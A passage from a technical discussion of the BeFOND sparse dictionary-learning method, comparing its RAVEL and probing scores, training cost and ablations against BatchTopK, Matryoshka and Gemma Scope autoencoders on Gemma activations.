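BeFOND's clearest advantage is on RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents alters one fact and leaves others alone. It scored 0.800 against BatchTopK's 0.719 for changing the target fact, and 0.854 against 0.776 for preserving the others. It also had the best RAVEL score at every dictionary size. The standard deviations between seeds were 0.001 for BeFOND and 0.004 for BatchTopK, too small for chance in training to explain the gap.

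BeFOND's advantage in probing is smaller and depends on dictionary size. With 16,384 latents, its single-latent accuracy was 0.771, against 0.768 for Matryoshka. With five latents, BeFOND and the two one-pass methods differed by at most 0.004 at every dictionary size. With a small dictionary, BeFOND was also no better at ranking texts with a property above texts without it. At 65,536 latents, its single-latent ranking score was 0.794, below 0.800 for BatchTopK and 0.801 for Matryoshka. This may be because on/off latents show whether a feature is present but hardly distinguish weak cases from strong ones.

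The comparison with Gemma Scope's published JumpReLU autoencoders is less controlled because BeFOND and the baselines in the table used whitened activations, which vary equally in all directions, while the Gemma Scope dictionaries kept their original preprocessing. BeFOND used a thousand times fewer tokens than the Gemma Scope dictionary with 524,288 latents, but this excludes the 500 million tokens that Vafaii and colleagues used to calculate the whitening. Counting those tokens reduces the difference to about sixteenfold, though a smaller sample might have been enough for the whitening.

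That Gemma Scope dictionary is also not the strongest one, since its single-latent accuracy is 0.774 and a Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,072 latents reaches 0.781. The best Gemma Scope dictionaries also scored slightly higher than BeFOND at 16,384 latents (0.773 against 0.771) and at 65,536 latents (0.779 against 0.776). BeFOND's lead on RAVEL is more reliable, because no Gemma Scope dictionary in the comparison scored above 0.756.

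BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same number of tokens, close to the factor of 12 that Chanin measured for MP-SAE. In that time, BatchTopK could have trained on 600 to 700 million tokens. More data might not have closed the gap on RAVEL, because the Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on billions of tokens and scored about the same as BatchTopK did with 50 million.

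The Gemma experiments didn't include matching pursuit, so they can't show whether BeFOND's form of competition works better than greedy selection on a language model. They also didn't measure absorption, which competition might not reduce. Suppose a parent feature's atom is p = (1, 0), a merged child atom is m = (1, 1), the activation is (1, 1), and the noise variance is 1. Once m is on, the support for p is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so BeFOND turns the parent's latent off, as matching pursuit does when there is a merged atom. No independent group appears to have replicated the results yet.

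### How much is due to the decoding rule?

The best available evidence on Gemma comes from the mean-field baseline, which, like BeFOND, decodes each input iteratively but trains its dictionary with Adam. It scored below BatchTopK on probing and RAVEL at every dictionary size, so iterative competition was not enough to beat a one-pass rule. However, the baseline differs from BeFOND in more than its learning rule, so we can't attribute the whole 0.142 gap on RAVEL to the rescaled updates.

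An ablation on synthetic data also supports this. Vafaii and colleagues kept BeFOND's natural-gradient decoding but replaced the rescaled dictionary updates with plain gradient descent. After 100,000 updates, this version still had a lower MCC and rare F1 than full BeFOND had after 1,000 (0.50 and 0.28). They tuned the two versions separately, which makes the comparison fairer but means other settings differed too. Plain gradient descent is also a weaker baseline than Adam, the optimiser used to train most autoencoders.

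Vafaii and colleagues varied the number of decoding steps from 1 to 40 on trained BeFOND dictionaries. RAVEL scores generally kept improving with more steps, but probing accuracy peaked within the first few. The dictionaries stayed the same, so the RAVEL improvement must come from better codes.

The results fit Barin-Pacela and colleagues' finding that a better solver helps little when the dictionary is poor, but they also show that a good learning rule needs adequate codes. Without suppression, BeFOND's dictionary was poor at high overlap even with the rescaled updates. The missing experiment would train a one-pass autoencoder with BeFOND's learning rule. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) comes close. According to Vafaii and colleagues, it applies a similar rescaling to the dictionary updates of a TopK autoencoder and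 keeps the learned encoder. Picozzi reports that the correction improves dictionary learning, so some of the benefit may be available without iterative decoding. Running that autoencoder on the same Gemma activations, with the same probing and RAVEL tests, would show how much of BeFOND's advantage comes from competition between features.
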